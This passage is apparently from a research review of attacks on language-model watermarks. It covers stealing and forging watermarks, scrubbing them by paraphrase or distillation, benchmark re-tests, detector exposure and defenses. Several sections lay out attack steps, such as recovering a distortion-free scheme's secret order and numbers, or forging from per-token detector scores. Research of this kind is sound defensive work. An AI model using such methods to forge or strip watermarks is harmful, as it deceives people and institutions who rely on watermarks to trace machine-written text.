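|---|---|---|---|
| Forged creative writing that passed | 85% | 13% | 10% |
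| Forged fake news that passed | 95% | 31% | 18% |
| Detected after ChatGPT paraphrase | 74% | 53% | 81% |
| Detected after the harsher DIPPER setting | 25% | 14% | 37% |

Shen and colleagues highlight an 88% improvement in resistance to forgery, the relative drop in the forgery rate from 85% to 10% on creative writing. Most of that drop comes from SEEK's longer context, since SelfHash with the same context reduces the rate to 13%. The more important gain is in resistance to removal. Lengthening SelfHash's context makes its watermark much easier to scrub, while SEEK keeps the longer context and survives paraphrasing better than either version of SelfHash. SEEK therefore weakens the trade-off between resisting forgery and resisting removal, although the harsher DIPPER setting still removed its watermark from most of the news texts.

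Shen and colleagues tested only part of the threat that the ETH team had described. They used the stealing attack to forge text, but did not test paraphrasing guided by stolen rules, the method that had broken SelfHash. They also tested distillation, which produced fewer successful forgeries against SEEK than against SelfHash, but they did not adapt either attack to SEEK.

An adapted attack could be more effective because SEEK's rules are simpler than its long context suggests. A token's color depends only on whether its group's hash value appears in the context, so each token has two possible states. An attacker who knew the scheme might learn those states without tabulating every combination of six tokens. Shen and colleagues themselves note earlier warnings that fewer green lists may make a watermark easier to learn.

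In *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, An, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a defense, designed mainly against malicious edits, that ties the green list to the text's meaning. They found that 53% to 66% of the most frequent tokens were truly green, compared with 80% to 82% for KGW. They measured only how well an attacker could recover the green list, not whether the attacker could forge text with it.

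### Recognizing a forgery

The ETH group also developed a way to detect forgeries without changing the watermark, described in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* by Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues. The method tests whether a text that passed the detector came from the provider's model or from someone who had learned the watermark from examples.

Forged texts carry traces because the forger's knowledge is incomplete. The provider's software can compute the green list for any context, but a forger can reliably choose green tokens only in contexts that appeared in the collected responses. Green tokens in a forged text should therefore be more common after familiar word combinations than after rare ones.

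The test measures this link between a token's color and the frequency of the surrounding word combination. The simpler version assumes that token colors are independent. When that assumption is doubtful, the provider can have a model continue the same opening and compare that continuation with the suspected forgery, which helps separate signs of forgery from patterns that would occur anyway.

Jovanović and colleagues applied the test to 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text watermarks. It flagged genuine text as forged about as often as expected from the chosen error rate, and detected forgeries with high power, much as it had for red-green schemes. Its power depends on the total length of the text, so a provider can identify forgery more reliably from a batch of suspected forgeries than from one short message.

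For SynthID-Text, the team tested only forgeries made by the unmodified stealing attack. They left open whether forgeries made by distillation would carry the same traces, and whether a more elaborate attack could avoid them.

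## Independent re-tests and the dispute over realistic attackers

Designers of new watermarks have used the ETH attack as a benchmark, and in their tests it usually forged the watermarks of older red-green schemes about as well as it had in 2024. Researchers who compare attacks have often measured much lower success rates for it. They also disagree about how much text a realistic attacker needs and what else that attacker can see.

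### Near-zero forgery in MarkSec

The lowest success rates come from *MarkSec*, a September 2026 benchmark from Zhejiang University. Its team adapted the ETH group's code to a shared test framework and gave the attack 30,000 watermarked texts. The targets were four KGW watermarks on Llama-3.1-8B, with a context size of one or three tokens and a green share of 25% or 50%. The attack produced 100 forgeries against each watermark. The detector accepted no forgeries for two of the watermarks and one for each of the other two. In 2024 the ETH team had reported 82% success against KGW-Soft, which also uses a context size of one token.

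Scrubbing went better for the attacker, but not by the benchmark's main measure. The ETH method removed the watermark from 75% to 88% of the texts that the detector had first caught. Its quality-gated success was only 41% to 53%, while the paraphraser DIPPER, which uses no stolen rules, reached 59% to 80%. Poor quality explains only part of the drop, because the second measure also counts texts that the detector had missed from the start. The average quality score was very close to the pass mark, so a slightly more lenient mark could have changed the result considerably.

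The two studies differed in many ways:

| | ETH study, 2024 | MarkSec, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for green tokens | 4 | 2 |
| Main target | SelfHash | Four ordinary KGW settings |
| Provider's model | Older models such as Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Prompts for forgery | Creative writing and harmful requests | Openings of web texts to continue |
| Code | The team's own | The same code, adapted |
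| Quality judge | GPT-4, at least 6.5 out of 10 | Prometheus, an open grading model, at least 3 out of 5 |
| False positive rate | 1 in 1,000 | Target of 1 in 100 |

The weaker watermark is a more likely explanation for the failed forgeries than the looser false positive rate, which should have helped the forger, or the choice of judge, which cannot explain forgeries that never got past the detector. A bonus of 4 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 55, compared with about 7 for a bonus of 2, and an attacker needs more text to learn a weaker bias. With the weaker watermark, the detector also caught only 64% to 75% of the model's genuine watermarked texts in these runs, so even a perfect imitation would have failed 25% to 36% of the time.

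That does not fully explain a result of zero. In the same four settings, 98% to 100% of the forgeries made with De-Mark, an attack that Chen, Wu and colleagues presented in 2025, passed the detector, and 47% to 64% passed both the detector and the quality judge. Forgeries can pass more often than genuine text because a forger can favor green tokens more heavily than the provider does. The watermarks could therefore be forged, so either the ETH method works poorly on weak watermarks in newer models, or something went wrong when the team adapted it.

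The removal results fit both explanations. DIPPER alone removed 78% of detected KGW watermarks from the same model in the main benchmark, so the stolen rules seem to have added little. De-Mark's results are also odd, because its scrubber removed nothing at a context size of three even though its forgeries passed at that size. The *MarkSec* team did not isolate the cause. It could have done so, for instance, by reproducing the 2024 result and then changing one condition at a time.

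Differences in text length also limit the scrubbing comparison. The benchmark capped its language-model rewriter at 256 new tokens, so its texts were probably far shorter than those in the ETH scrubbing tests, and their watermarks were probably easier to remove by plain paraphrasing.

MarkSec also tested the random-walk attack, with each walk limited to 200 steps. Across six watermarks and three models, it removed the watermark from an average of 79% of detected web-text continuations, but success averaged only 36% when the output also had to pass a quality check. On book reports, that figure was 17%. Asking a language model to rewrite the text did much better, at 69% on the web texts and 76% to 85% against SynthID-Text. These results are consistent with Harel-Canada and colleagues' view that preserving text quality is a major obstacle for the random walk. They also suggest that someone who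 wants to remove the watermark from a short text has little reason to steal the watermark first.

### Other attempts to reproduce the attack

Two groups that proposed rival attacks also measured low success rates for the ETH method. An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, ran it against KGW with a bonus of 3, and 10% to 42% of its forgeries passed at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. Their detector also flagged 8% to 14% of the text from models with no watermark, far more than the nominal rate, so the lowest result is no better than chance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, measured success rates of 6% to 19% on KGW, using a third of the original query budget.

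Teams proposing defenses, by contrast, found that the attack forged most texts, both in the single-key tests by Aremu and colleagues, which also used about a third of the budget, and in Shen and colleagues' tests against SelfHash. Results from attack and defense proposals both deserve some caution, since a new attack looks better beside a weak rival and a new defense looks better against a strong attack. MarkSec proposes neither, which gives its result more weight, but a single failed reproduction cannot outweigh several successful ones under different conditions.

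Rival attacks, like the ETH method, can do worse in independent re-tests. In An, Park and colleagues' own tests of DITTO, 70% to 99% of forgeries passed a KGW detector. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, re-ran DITTO with a very small attacker model and a harder task, rewording a given text while keeping its meaning. Its success rate on KGW was 1%.

### Attacks that need less

These newer attacks try to relax the assumptions of the 2024 study. Zhang, Chen and colleagues object that the ETH method blends several guesses about which preceding tokens matter into one map of the green lists, always in the same proportions. Their method, Adaptive Stealing, keeps a separate map for each guess and chooses among them at every word. With 2,000 texts, it matched what the ETH method achieved with 10,000.

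Experiments support the criticism. When a map matched how the watermark used its context, forgeries were almost perfectly distinguishable from ordinary text, with an AUROC above 0.99. Blending all eight maps equally lowered this to about 0.83. But when the watermark used four preceding tokens and the attacker assumed three, no map did well, and Adaptive Stealing reached only 0.61.

DITTO works by distillation. The attacker trains a small model on watermarked text, measures how the training changes how likely it is to choose each word, and adds the difference to the model that writes the forgery. This requires no knowledge of the watermarking scheme. RLSpoofer needs only 100 passages, each paired with a watermarked paraphrase. It trains a paraphraser by rewarding word choices that resemble those in the watermarked versions, provided the meaning is preserved. De-Mark repeatedly prompts the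 watermarked model to choose between particular tokens and infers the green list from its choices.

| Attack | What the attacker collects | Knowledge of the scheme | Headline forgery result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH method | 30,000 responses | Design and parameters, not the key | About 80% on SelfHash |
| Adaptive Stealing | 10,000 responses | Neither key nor parameters | 36–48% on KGW |
| DITTO | 10,000 responses | None | 70–99% on KGW |
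| De-Mark | About 20,000 token-level queries in MarkSec | Red-green design | 98–100% on KGW in MarkSec |
| RLSpoofer | 100 pairs of texts | None | 62% on PF, a distortion-free scheme |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the attacks, because the teams used different detectors, models and quality requirements. Only the ETH and RLSpoofer figures include a check on the text itself, and RLSpoofer's check measures whether the text kept its meaning, not whether it is well written.

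DITTO also bears on whether distillation can forge SynthID-Text, a question the ETH group left open. On creative writing, 84% and 89% of the forgeries passed at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. On book reports, the rates were 13% and 6%, close to the 9% and 7% for unwatermarked text. Distillation can evidently transfer the SynthID-Text signal, but not reliably across different kinds of writing. Adaptive Stealing did worse, with rates of 4% to 13%.

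### Is the query budget a real barrier?

An attacker needs little money. Even the ETH group's largest collection would have cost about $130. At the same rate, the 10,000 responses used in several later attacks would cost $14, and 100 watermarked paraphrases would cost about 14 cents if they were of similar length.

Rate limits would slow an attacker but might not stop one. If a provider allowed each account 100 responses a day, collecting 30,000 would take 300 days with one account but 30 days with ten. *MarkSec* classifies the ETH method as needing neither live interaction with the model nor the prompts behind the texts, so an attacker could in principle collect responses that other people had published, provided they could tell which model wrote them.

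Abuse monitoring could matter more, and it would affect the attacks unequally. Ordinary requests for essays and stories blend in with normal use, but De-Mark's queries stand out because they ask thousands of times for a choice between specified tokens, and in MarkSec each set of 100 forgeries took more than eleven hours. Claude Fable 5.1 refused many of the unusual requests in Desyatirikov's watermark test, so a live service can obstruct such probing even if nobody designed it to. None of the teams behind these attacks tried them on a commercial service with monitoring, and its effectiveness is unknown.

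Some forgeries don't require learning the watermark. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024), Pang, Hu and colleagues described what they called "piggyback" spoofing, in which an attacker changes a few words of a genuine response so that it says something false or offensive but keeps its watermark. Query limits cannot prevent this, but the attacker has to start from text the model would generate.

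### What a public detector gives away

Pang and colleagues also showed how an attacker could use a public detector to forge watermarks with fewer queries, and proposed adding random noise to the detector's scores as a defense. The ETH attacker had no access to a detector. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference access makes in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* They compared an attacker with no detector to attackers who could see a yes-or-no verdict, an overall p-value or a score for every token, at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

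A detector's yes-or-no verdict hardly helped with forgery. Success rates stayed at or below about 1%, because attackers could not tell from the verdict which words to change. The verdict helped modestly with removal, because attackers could stop as soon as the detector no longer flagged the text. Against one distortion-free watermark, paraphrasing succeeded 70% of the time without access to a detector and 81% with it.

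But when the attacker could see a score for every token, forgery reached 79% against a red-green watermark and 56% against the distortion-free one. Publishing only the p-value is not much safer, because an attacker can submit a text with and without a word and work out that word's score from the difference. This takes many more queries, though, and a provider could limit them.

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise: the provider watermarks with two keys, publishes a detector for one and keeps the other secret. A forger who follows the public detector strengthens only the public half of the signal, and the provider can test for the imbalance. When forgers ignored the secret half, at most 23% of forgeries passed both private checks. Up to 45% passed when forgers deliberately held back, so forgery is a substantial risk if the detector reveals detailed scores.

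The imbalance test does not catch watermark stealing. An attacker who learns from ordinary responses picks up both halves equally, so the forgery looks balanced. Keeping a detector private, as Anthropic largely does, therefore blocks attacks that depend on detailed feedback but not the one the ETH team described.

### Do distortion-free watermarks resist stealing?

The ETH team suggested in 2024 that distortion-free watermarks might resist stealing, since they leave no bias on average over keys. Whether this is true matters because production systems use distortion-free methods, according to Milis and colleagues, who cite work from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

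Reynolds, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models*, attacked a scheme with two secrets, a shuffled order of the vocabulary and a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. At each step the provider's software adds up the token probabilities in the shuffled order and picks the token at which the running total reaches the next secret number. The attacker can recover both secrets in turn:

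1. The attacker asks the model to choose between two equally likely tokens. The answer shows which comes first in the shuffled order, and enough such comparisons sort the vocabulary.
2. Each token in a watermarked response then confines the corresponding secret number to an interval. If the tokens ahead of it had a combined probability of 0.40 and the token itself had 0.15, the number lies between 0.40 and 0.55. Further responses narrow the range.

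The attacker cannot tell the true order from its reverse. Reynolds and colleagues proved that this does not matter, because reversing the order and subtracting every secret number from 1 produces the same text. They report successful forgery on four open models. In one example, the detector gave a forged text a p-value of 0.0002, compared with 0.0001 for a genuine one.

This disproves the idea that being distortion-free is enough, but the attacker has considerable advantages. The attacker needs access to the model's token probabilities and can query a public detector that returns p-values. Every response must also start at the same point in the secret sequence, whereas the fixed-sampling schemes that Gloaguen and colleagues tested can start at many different points. SynthID-Text has no such sequence to recover. Fully sorting a 50,000-token vocabulary would take about 780,000 comparisons,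 although a partial order can be enough.

RLSpoofer's 62% on PF is stronger evidence in one respect, since it required neither a detector nor token probabilities. However, Milis and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the ETH method itself on a distortion-free watermark. The method forged most texts without access to a detector when the context size was two, but its success rate never exceeded 3% when the context size was three. As with StealthInk, averaging over keys does not help a provider that uses a fixed key, so the watermark's protection here came from how rarely its contexts recurred.
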